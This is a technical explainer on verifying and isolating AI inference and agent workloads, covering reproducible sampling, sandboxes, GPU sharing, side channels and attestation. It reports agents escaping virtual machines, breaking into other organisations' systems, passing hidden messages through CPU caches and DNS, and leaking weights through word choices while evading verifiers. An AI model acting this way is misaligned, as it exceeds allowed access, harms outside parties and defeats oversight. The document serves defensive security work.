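# Isolated execution, controlled randomness and runtime integrity monitoring for AI workloads

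## What has to be protected when a model runs

Together, isolated execution, controlled randomness and runtime integrity monitoring help an operator or auditor show that a computer running an AI model ran only the specified computation. Isolation keeps other programs, other customers and outside networks from influencing the job. Controlled randomness ties every random choice to a known starting number, so that somebody else can repeat the computation later. Monitoring compares what the job did with what it should have done. Most published work concerns large language models, which produce text, and in particular inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests.

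Protection is needed because customers see so little of what happens when a model runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of how to identify a model from its answers, describes resellers and aggregators that stand between a model's maker and the customer, who sends a model's name and gets text back. It cites Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. That count does not separate fraud from a bug or an undocumented setting, which would first require a fairly exact account of what should happen between a question and its answer.

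### The path of a request

The example here is Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta released for anyone to download. It consists of about eight billion numbers, called weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. They sit in the memory of a GPU, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, serves the model. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through vLLM's code as it stood in August 2025.

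A request reaches the server as a text prompt with a few settings. The server splits the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters, each with its own number). If several copies of the model are running, the server sends the request to the least busy one. vLLM scores how busy each copy is by counting each waiting request four times and each running request once. A copy with two waiting and three running scores 11, so it gets the request before a copy with three waiting and none running, which scores 12. Other customers' traffic therefore affects which machine does the work.

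On that machine, a scheduler selects a batch of requests to go through the GPU together. vLLM joins their tokens into one long sequence and masks it so that each request uses only its own tokens. Requests enter and leave the batch after every step, so a request's batch may change many times before its reply is complete.

The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. This forward pass is a long series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. The server keeps intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. By default, vLLM also reuses these results for later requests that begin with the same text, so part of the computation behind a reply may have taken place earlier, during someone else's request.

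The pass ends in logits, one score for each token that could come next. To turn the logits z into probabilities, the server divides them by a number T, the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If only three tokens exist, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 1.0, and 63.9%, 25.7% and 10.4% at 1.1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, and at temperature zero the server takes the token with the highest score. Two filters can narrow the choice. Top-k keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. In the example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, so the first two stay and the third drops out.

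The draw uses a pseudorandom generator, whose numbers look random but follow entirely from a starting value, the seed. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe in *DiFR*, vLLM draws one noise value g_i for each token and picks the token with the largest z_i + T × g_i. With the three logits above, a temperature of 1.0 and noise of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so vLLM picks the second token, although the first was more probable. Anyone with the same logits and seed will get the same token. A shift of a few hundredths in the logits would not change the choice here, because the top two totals differ by 0.4, but it could when two totals are almost tied.

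The server appends the chosen token and runs the model again on that token alone, using the earlier results stored in the KV cache. This step, called decode, repeats until the model produces an end marker, the reply reaches its length limit or a stop string appears. The server then turns the tokens back into text and returns it. Each token is an input to all later ones, so one different choice early on can change the rest of the reply.

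### Writing out the specification

Karvonen and colleagues' method checks a service's outputs against a trusted re-run. They define a specification as a full description of the expected process: the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. Precision is the number of bits used to store each value. The bf16 format uses 16 bits, or two bytes, so eight billion weights take up about 16 GB. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits. At four bits each, they would take up about 4 GB, but the whole model would be rounded more coarsely.

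The specification below takes its values from the reference configuration in *DiFR* and adds the file hash, the fixed code version and the chat template.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a cryptographic hash of the files |
| Code | vLLM at one fixed version, with its tokenizer and chat template |
| Precision | bf16 for weights and activations, no quantization of the KV cache |
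| Hardware | One H200 GPU, with no splitting of the model across GPUs |
| Temperature | 1.0 |
| Top-p | 0.95 |
| Top-k | 50 |
| Seed | One fixed integer, on record with the request |
| Length limit | 512 tokens |

If a specification leaves out the chat template, the fixed text that the server wraps around a user's message, it gives no basis for deciding whether a service that uses a different template is at fault. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues compared five public services for Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy of the model. Three of the five clearly diverged, and two of those three were using an older template with an older system prompt. The researchers thought this probably explained a substantial part of the difference, and they did not treat the scores as a measure of quality.

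Settings that a client leaves out can also take unexpected values. vLLM documents defaults of temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, no top-k filter, no seed and a limit of 16 tokens. According to vLLM's *OpenAI compatible server*, the server also applies any configuration file in the model's repository, which can override these defaults. For Llama 3.3 70B, a larger relative of the example model, Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) gives the file's values as temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. A client who omits the temperature and expects 1.0 would get 0.6. An operator can disable the file when launching the server. Even explicit values can change. The code treats a seed of −1 as no seed and raises any temperature between zero and 0.01 to 0.01. It is therefore worth recording the values that the sampler used, which may differ from those in the client's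 request.

A fixed seed does not by itself guarantee the same reply twice. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat replies from its own models. The main reason is that even untampered runs can round their logits differently. Here, a "departure" means a difference from the specification that this benign numerical noise does not explain.

### Five kinds of departure

A deliberate departure can be harder to detect than an accidental one, because whoever causes it may try to hide it. Rare departures are also harder to detect than constant ones. If a departure affects every reply, even a small random sample will contain it. If it affects one reply in 10,000, an auditor has to draw about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and still has to recognise it.

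A **software bug** is an honest mistake by the people who write or configure the serving software. A wrong temperature or an old template affects every request, while a fault in a code path that only certain batch sizes or prompt lengths trigger may be very rare. *DiFR* simulates a case in between, in which the sampler ignores the logits for 1% of tokens and picks at random among the top 2 or the top 32. A reply of 512 tokens would contain about five such picks, and about 99.4% of replies of that length would contain at least one.

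**Hardware faults** are unintentional. A defective or ageing chip can return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is likely to be rare across a fleet and to cluster on particular machines, where it may come and go with the chip's temperature or recur only for certain inputs. The effect on a reply ranges from none, if the discrepancy is too small to change a token, to nonsense.

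**A cheaper or different model.** A provider may substitute another model to save money. *NanoZK* (2026), which proposes cryptographic proofs of inference, assumes that the user trusts the provider with the prompt but not with the choice of model. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing framework, tests replacing Llama 3 70B with the 8B model, Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, and bf16 with the 8-bit format FP8. Using FP8 is a violation only if the provider promised bf16. Silicon Flow, one of the services in the *DiFR* comparison, advertised FP8 and behaved like FP8, so it was not misleading users.

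Substitution tends to be steady, because a provider saves more when the cheaper model handles more of the traffic. It can still leave only a faint trace in each token. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking inference on other people's machines, notes that quantization produces systematic deviations that may be small at each position but accumulate over long sequences. A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model, which makes substitution somewhat rarer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this routing dilution and treats it as a separate problem.

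**Deliberate tampering** occurs when an intruder, an insider or the provider changes the computation to alter what certain users receive or to pass an inspection. Whoever does this chooses how often to do it and has good reason to do it rarely. They may alter replies only on one subject or for one customer, and behave well wherever they expect a check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor who tests only at temperature zero, where no seed is necessary, lets a provider pass by running the right model at temperature zero and a degraded one at all other temperatures. A low rate of deviation in a sample is therefore weaker evidence against tampering than against a bug, unless the provider could not have predicted the sample.

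Both users' prompts and the model's weights have to be protected from leaking. Another tenant on the same machine, an administrator of the host or an attacker inside the server could take either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies, by choosing words that an accomplice outside can decode. The paper distinguishes leaks that finish before anybody can react, leaks over days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. The attacker chooses how fast to leak, and a patient one would change the model's word choices only rarely. A leak through shared memory or a network connection need not change the replies at all.

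### How the controls depend on one another

This last case shows why isolation has to come first. If somebody copies the prompts out of memory while the model computes exactly as specified, no comparison of outputs will detect it. Isolation limits who can read or influence the run, but it does not show whether the run was correct. If the temperature is wrongly set to 1.1, a perfectly isolated server will still sample at 1.1.

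Reproducibility makes that kind of error visible, and the benefit is clearest for a small model such as the example. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports a test of a generic classifier that saw only the text of replies. The classifier separated a 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B from the original perfectly, but for the 8B model it scored 0.53 on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect. With a shared seed, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization of Llama 3.1 8B with high accuracy after about 100 to 500 tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the seed's advantage, because the classifier was crude and the seeded test requires a copy of the weights. The seed helps because it nearly always leaves only one expected token at each position, whereas without it many replies are plausible, including those of a slightly damaged model.

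The hardware matters as well as the seed. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard *DiFR* score did not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the researchers counted several GPU types as equally honest, because differences between the machines masked the effect. When provider and verifier used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A tighter specification can therefore help an auditor detect smaller deviations.

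Reproducibility helps detect faults only if someone regularly compares the outputs with those of a copy that does not share the fault. A bug in the serving code is as repeatable as correct code, so a re-run on the same faulty build will match the original output to the last bit. In the design of Rinberg and colleagues, the server at the entrance logs every input and output with the model release, code version and seed. A separate verification server recomputes a random subset, and a security team investigates large discrepancies.

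This monitoring depends on isolation, as its listed assumptions show. The verification server must be honest. The log must be append-only, and any alteration must leave a trace. No output may leave the data centre without a matching input, and the attacker must have no side channel such as timing. The attacker must also be unable to predict which replies the verifier will select, or he could put his message in the others. Recomputing tokens does not establish any of these conditions. If the compromised server could write to the log or read the verifier's random choices, the checks would still pass but would provide very little assurance.

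All of this shows only that a model ran as specified, and the specification may be flawed. If Llama 3.1 8B gives dangerous advice or gets a sum wrong, a faithful re-run repeats the mistake and the monitor records a match. The same happens if somebody planted a hidden behaviour in the weights before the operator computed their hash. Rinberg and colleagues concede that their own scheme offers no defence against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

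## Isolating the workload from other tenants, the host and the network

Two kinds of program need isolation on a machine that runs a model. The first is the model server, such as vLLM running Llama 3.1 8B, which the operator isolates to stop outsiders from reading prompts and weights or changing the computation. The second is code that a model writes and runs when it works as an agent, carrying out a task with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The operator isolates this code mostly to stop it from reaching anything outside. The same mechanisms serve both purposes. Most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns agents, because several AI developers found that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

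### From a restricted process to a separate machine

Every program on an ordinary computer depends on the operating-system kernel, which controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Programs request these resources through system calls. A flaw in the kernel can give one program control of the whole machine, endangering every workload on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware among several virtual machines.

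| Type of isolation | What neighbours still share | What must fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Operating-system kernel, many files | The access rules or the operating-system kernel | Very little |
| Container | Operating-system kernel, device drivers | A setting or the operating-system kernel | Very little |
| Container with gVisor | The host's operating-system kernel, behind a filter | gVisor, then the host's operating-system kernel | Slower system calls |
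| Lightweight virtual machine | Hypervisor, processor and its caches | The hypervisor or the processor's own protections | A fraction of a second at start-up, some memory |
| Full virtual machine with its own GPU | Hypervisor, processor and its caches | The hypervisor or the controls on the GPU's memory access | Slower start, idle GPU capacity |
| Separate machine without a network | The building, its power supply and its staff | A person or device that carries data across | Staff and equipment on site |

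A restricted process is an ordinary program that runs under extra rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works this way on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that, by default, commands can write inside the project folder but cannot access the network. They can also read most files elsewhere on the machine, because compilers and build tools need libraries stored there. The readable files may include some that contain access keys. The agent could also alter a tool installed in the project folder, and the user's editor might later run that tool without these restrictions. An operator should therefore distrust every file that an isolated workload has written.

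A container gives a program its own limited view of the machine. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Linux containers use namespaces to hide other processes, files and networks, control groups to limit processor time and memory, and seccomp, which can block selected system calls. How well a container holds a capable model depends heavily on its settings. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* cites SandboxEscapeBench, which tested nine models on 18 container-escape scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time. Where the container had a common misconfiguration, such as administrator privileges or write access to the host's folders, frontier models escaped every time. The person citing these figures founded Edera, which sells a stronger form of isolation, but the present risk may well be higher than the figures suggest,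 since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025. Checking the settings before launch removes the misconfigurations and leaves the shared operating-system kernel as the weak point.

gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, reduces that exposure. It intercepts many of the container's system calls and handles them itself, so fewer reach the host. An attacker might first have to take over gVisor and then find a second flaw in the host's operating-system kernel. The cost depends on how often a program makes system calls. A job that opens thousands of small files makes many and may slow down noticeably, while an inference server spends most of its time on GPU arithmetic and should lose much less.

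Lightweight virtual machines go further by giving each sandbox its own operating-system kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for short cloud jobs, is designed to start each machine in 125 milliseconds with about 5 MB of extra memory. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside such machines. The delay hardly matters for an inference server, because loading the example model's 16 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes eight seconds. Starting a fresh virtual machine for each of 100,000 short agent tasks would take about three and a half hours of machine time in total.

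OpenAI puts a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). A program that breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine and does not control the physical server. But OpenAI said in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) that agents it had told to attack its research environment found ways out of virtual machines.

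A full virtual machine emulates more devices than a lightweight one, so it starts more slowly and exposes more code to attackers. It is lower in the table only because it is paired with a dedicated GPU, so no other tenants share the chip that holds the weights and prompts.

Physical separation, or air-gapping, removes the network route altogether. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, covers an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories ask organisations to make disconnection from the internet the default for models that can carry out cyberattacks. In Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that full physical separation would be worthwhile, because research teams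 would have to work at data centres around the world.

Whether Adler is right depends on the workload. A public inference service cannot use an air gap because it has to receive requests and send replies. A server that only recomputes a few logged replies could use one if somebody carried the logs to it, but the results would arrive later, and an attack already under way would continue until they did.

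### Sharing a GPU

Virtual machines isolate tenants from one another on the host's processor and main memory. A GPU has its own memory, caches and driver (the software through which programs control it), so an operator has to decide separately how to share it. Operators share chips to save money. In *sNPU*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that most of the machine learning workloads they analysed used less than half of the computing capacity of a core in Google's TPU, a chip built for AI. A customer whose job uses 40% of a dedicated chip pays for two and a half times as much computing as the job needs.

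**Time-slicing** lets jobs take turns on the whole GPU. Each job normally has its own address space, so it cannot directly read another job's data in main GPU memory. The jobs still share memory capacity, caches and the driver. One job can fill the memory and make another fail, and a serious driver fault may stop them all.

Data can also remain on the chip between jobs. Feng and colleagues describe LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability on Apple, AMD and Qualcomm platforms that let one job read data another had left in an accelerator's local memory, a small, fast store next to the arithmetic units. Encrypting the main memory does not prevent this, because data inside the chip stays unencrypted while the chip works on it. The operator or the driver has to clear local memory before the next job starts.

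**Hardware partitions** divide the chip. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), creates up to seven partitions, each with its own arithmetic units, share of the level-two cache and part of the memory. Another tenant therefore cannot fill a workload's memory or push its data out of that cache. The partitions still share the power supply, the cooling and the connection to the host. Partitions running under one operating system also share a driver.

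The example model would need a larger partition than the smallest one on an H200, which gets about an eighth of the GPU's 141 GB of memory, or 18 GB. The weights take up 16 GB, which leaves hardly any room for the KV cache. The specification should record the partition's size, because a kernel may divide its work differently when fewer arithmetic units are available.

**Whole-device assignment**, also called GPU passthrough, gives one virtual machine direct access to a physical GPU. The driver runs inside that virtual machine, and LinuxInsider describes the speed as near-native. No other tenant uses the GPU's memory or caches at the same time, but the chip's firmware carries over from one customer to the next, as does any data the provider fails to clear. The host must restrict which parts of main memory the GPU can read and write, or a compromised GPU could access other virtual machines'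 data.

Those memory checks can reduce performance. On AI accelerators built into phone chips, Feng and colleagues report losses of up to 15% to 20% in real applications, though their prototype with a different checking unit brought the loss close to zero. The loss is probably smaller on a data-centre GPU, which keeps weights in its own memory and so sends far less traffic through the check.

gVisor adds less protection for GPU work than the table suggests. To use an NVIDIA GPU, a program inside gVisor sends commands that gVisor passes on to the host's driver, so a flaw in that driver can still be within reach. And under every arrangement so far, somebody who controls the host can read the workload's ordinary memory. Preventing that takes encrypted memory and attestation.

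### Network rules, brokers and logs

The safest starting rule for outbound traffic is to block everything and then allow named destinations. An inference server for Llama 3.1 8B needs to reach only a log collector and the gateway that sends it requests and receives its replies. It does not need to download packages or contact public websites while it runs, because the operator can load the weights and code beforehand.

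Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules for agents in cybersecurity evaluations. By default, the sandbox can contact only the model's API, access keys stay outside the sandbox, and the evaluator verifies the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

Some jobs need an outside service, and a broker can give them limited access to it. The broker is a program outside the boundary that checks each request against a list of permitted operations and makes the call itself. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* recommends that the broker add the password or access token after the request has left the sandbox, because any code inside can read a secret stored there, including code from a software library the agent installed. For the same reason, Cloudflare treats the whole sandbox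 as the smallest unit of trust and advises a separate one for each user or job.

A broker that fetches one named file exposes much less than one that forwards any request to an approved website. GitLab, the software development platform, warns that every service on an allow list extends the workload's reach. An agent that takes over one of those services can use all of that service's connections.

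Isolation rules protect a workload only if they are in force. GitLab's sandbox for coding agents has three requirements, including sandboxing software in the container image and sufficient privileges to start it. If any requirement is not met, the job runs normally but without protection, and the only sign is a warning in its log. GitLab has since added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead, although it cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container images. A more general safeguard is to run a short test inside the sandbox before the real job. The test tries to open a forbidden connection and write to a forbidden folder, and the job starts only if both attempts fail.

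The append-only log should sit outside the boundary, on a system that accepts new entries from the workload and refuses changes, deletions and reads. To make later alterations visible, the collector can chain the entries with a cryptographic hash H, a function whose short output changes if its input changes at all:

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, entry_n)

The collector regularly copies the latest value to another machine. If somebody edits entry 500 in a log of 10,000, every value from h_500 onwards changes, and the copied value no longer matches. The chain doesn't help detect entries that were false from the start, and a compromised server might report only harmless traffic. The firewall and the broker should therefore keep their own records of what passed through them.

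### What leaks through timing, contention and power

Isolation blocks the normal ways of reading and sending data, but a side channel carries information through a physical effect, such as how long an operation takes or how much power it uses.

vLLM's reuse of earlier results creates a timing channel between customers, because the first token arrives sooner when a prompt begins like somebody else's recent one. A customer could send guesses and measure the delay to learn what others had asked. The operator can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, but the server then has to repeat more work.

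Contention occurs when two jobs compete for a cache or memory bandwidth. One job can measure its own slowdowns to infer when its neighbour is busy, and sometimes what kind of operation it is running. Power use reveals similar patterns to anyone who can read the chip's sensors or notice the chip slowing down. MIG removes some contention by giving each partition its own cache and memory, but the partitions still share a power supply.

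OpenAI's tests in 2026 demonstrated a contention channel on ordinary processors. 虎嗅网 describes two agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical server, with no network connection and no file that both could write. One agent pushed data out of the shared processor cache. The other timed reads of its own data and decoded the message from the pattern of fast and slow reads. In most of the tests, OpenAI had given the agents a hint about the general approach or the encoding. The tests show that the channel works when both sides cooperate, but they provide much less evidence about how often agents would find it unaided or whether one could spy on an unwilling neighbour. Time-sliced GPU jobs also share caches, so the same kind of channel is plausible there, but its speed on a GPU would have to be measured separately.

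The speed of a leak determines which secrets are at risk. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, while the 16 GB of weights would take about 4,000 years. At a million bits per second, the weights would take about a day and a half. An operator who cannot rule out the faster rate should give sensitive workloads their own physical machine, so that they don't share a cache with other tenants.

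### Environments that were less isolated than their operators believed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simple failure of network isolation. The evaluations asked Claude models to break into fictional companies in a simulated network, and the prompt said that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, had left the connection open without Irregular or Anthropic knowing, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April 2026, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting a review on 23 July.

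A connection attempt from inside each test machine would have exposed the mistake before the first run. Finding it from the models' behaviour was far harder. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access. Someone picking transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. Anthropic says two safeguards were missing: validation of every internet path beforehand and live monitoring of the logs. It later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

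OpenAI's failure the same month was harder to catch because the company had tested its sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandbox had no direct internet connection but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They also used the service to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

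The connection test that would have caught Anthropic's mistake could have passed here, since the direct route was closed. A more useful check would have been for the operator to list, for each service a workload could reach, what that service could reach in turn and whether separate workloads could both write to it and read from it. The list would have shown that only one service separated the agents from the internet, and that supposedly separate jobs shared a place to leave messages. It could not have revealed the unknown flaws, but it would have shown how much the isolation depended on there being none.

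OpenAI also missed chances to catch the problem while it was happening. An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service, removed exposed credentials and tightened access. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and a way to exchange messages. Repeating the same check would have shown that the rebuilt service still had its outside connection and still gave separate jobs somewhere to write.

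OpenAI has since adopted the rule that compromising one workload or one supporting service must not be enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. An operator could apply this rule to software packages by copying approved versions in advance to a read-only store with no outside connection.

Another gap appeared on 20 September in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, a name server inside OpenAI's environment forwarded lookups to the outside, and an agent in training used them to send questions to a public chatbot. A test lookup of an outside name from inside the environment would have revealed the gap. Monitoring flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and a person ended the run about two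 and a half hours later. An operator should therefore test the stop mechanism as well as the network boundary, by triggering a harmless violation and checking that the run ends. OpenAI now restricts lookups to approved names and record types and blocks the route at two independent layers.

OpenAI then used its own models to look for weaknesses in the improved environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. The environment is offline in that models browse saved copies of web pages, but it keeps outside connections for metrics, logs and authentication. 虎嗅网 reports that the agents got the metrics service to contact outside addresses for them, much as the package service had done in July.

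OpenAI's statement says the agents found no internet route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The company fixed the problems it found and resumed frontier training on 1 October. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

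## Proving which software and weights were loaded

An administrator who controls the host could read the workload's memory or start a modified server in place of the specified one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent the reading and expose the substitution. The processor encrypts the workload's memory with a key that the host's software never holds. In a procedure called attestation, it also signs a report of the software it loaded, which a remote verifier can check before sending the machine anything secret.

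For AI work, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Existing programs such as vLLM can run inside one without changes.

### From the first hash to the decryption key

Attestation starts before the operating system does. The firmware hashes the first piece of software, and each piece then hashes the next before handing over control. The hashes go into a measurement register. Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice and can only extend it:

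R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

The sign ‖ joins two values end to end, and H is a cryptographic hash function, as in the chained log of the previous section. Suppose a machine loads its firmware, an operating system image and a vLLM image, in that order. If someone changes one line of the vLLM image, the register's final value will differ from the expected one. The operating system extended the register before the modified server ran, so the server could restore the expected value only by breaking the hash function.

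The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The machine puts the nonce and the register values into a report and signs it with a key held in hardware. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the chip maker's root certificate, which shows that a genuine chip signed the report. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, because otherwise the host could replace the server and keep presenting an old report. Finally, the verifier compares the register values with the expected ones and checks that debug mode was off, since a host can inspect a workload in debug mode.

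The key to the weights should be released only after the TEE's signed report has been checked. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how to do this. The weights are encrypted in ordinary storage, and a key management service holds the key. The TEE generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. After checking the report, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. The host relays these messages but cannot decrypt the last one. If the public key were outside the signed report, the host could attach its own public key to a genuine report, obtain the weights' key and decrypt the weights.

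Customers can protect their prompts in the same way, by checking the report and encrypting the prompts with the TEE's public key. The provider can still read prompts if it decrypts them at its gateway before forwarding them to the TEE.

Where the key service runs matters as much as the cryptography. Running it in the operator's ordinary cloud account is most convenient, but an intruder who takes over that account can edit the access policy and obtain the key without any attestation. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy. Running the service on the model owner's machine removes these risks, but the owner must then write the attestation checks correctly. The service can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it, but some current TEEs lack the persistent storage this requires.

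The launch measurement may not identify the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the TEE runs a generic program that loads whichever model it receives, so the measurement would be the same for any model. To tie the report to particular weights, the loader can hash the decrypted weights and either extend a register with the hash or place the hash beside the nonce, before it requests the report that customers will see. The expected hash comes from the specification or the publisher's signature. NVIDIA, for instance, signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

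### Extending the protection to a GPU

The CPU's protection covers only the processor and its encrypted memory, but the forward pass runs on a GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend protection to the GPU.

One route uses an accelerator with native support, meaning the chip decrypts data itself, switches off debugging during the computation and signs its own report. The accelerator may hold the only decryption key, in which case programs on the host just forward encrypted data. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU can decrypt the data and encrypt it again for the accelerator. An engine like vLLM needs this second arrangement because its tokenizer and scheduler run on the CPU and work with the prompt.

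The other route bridges the CPU's TEE to an accelerator that has no such features. The operator either relies on hardware rules that let only the TEE reach the accelerator, or treats the entire virtual machine as the TEE, with the accelerator inside it. Data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach is "not airtight". Their design does not cover the links between accelerators, so an operator who splits a model across several chips has to protect that traffic by other means.

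NVIDIA GPUs have supported confidential computing natively since the H100. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source driver and intercepted its exchanges with the GPU to work out how the system starts up. Their server combined H100s with AMD processors running SEV-SNP. The host assigns a GPU to the confidential virtual machine. A security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on the remaining firmware before running it. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive the session keys from it. The GPU also signs an attestation report with a key that traces back to one NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture.

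A verifier needs two reports, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about its firmware and mode. A valid GPU report alone would give little assurance, because the virtual machine holds the prompts before it sends them on and has full rights to configure the GPU.

PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, is outside the trusted area. The driver encrypts bulk data with AES-GCM, a cipher that also reveals alterations, and puts it in a shared buffer for the GPU to fetch. Commands to the GPU travel through a separate encrypted channel. On servers with several of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, the hardware also encrypts traffic over NVLink, the fast direct link between GPUs.

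According to Gu and colleagues, code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory for the GPU to process them, so the protection comes from blocking the host's access. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe GPU memory as encrypted too, but their list of encrypted boundaries contains only the links, and they did not audit any security property. Whether the memory is encrypted would matter mainly against an attacker who can physically probe the memory chips.

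### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with and without protection on the same server, with Intel Xeon processors that support TDX and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They published the results in June 2026. Both work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in showing low overhead, though they also report cases where the overhead was high. SGLang, in the table, is an open-source serving engine like vLLM. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, while a dense model uses all of them.

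| Workload | Model | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving with SGLang as released | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34–39% less throughput |
| Serving with vLLM as released, batch of 8 | Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 33% less throughput |
| Serving with patched SGLang, ten combinations of prompt and reply length | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 1.2% less at the median, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving, 2,048-token replies | MiniMax-M2.7 (mixture of experts) | 4 | 1.5% less throughput |
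| Serving, 2,048-token replies | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8–3.6% less throughput |
| Serving, 256-token replies | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 14.4% less throughput |
| Training in bf16 | Dense, 41 billion weights | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training in FP8 | Dense, 41 billion weights | 8 | 24% more time per step |
| Training | Mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | 8 | 11% more time per step |

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic on the GPU. On a single GPU, the delay comes from submitting kernels, because each submission takes about 12 microseconds longer through the encrypted channel. vLLM makes about 185 submissions per decode step, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. Larger batches spread this delay over more tokens. A server can also record a series of kernels as a CUDA graph and submit them all at once. In a synthetic test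 with 181 kernel launches per step, confidential mode made the step 2.4 times as long when the program submitted each kernel separately, and 4% longer when it used one graph.

SGLang also loses speed because confidential mode forces the GPU to wait while finished tokens are copied back to the CPU. Normally, the engine copies them while the GPU computes the next step. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

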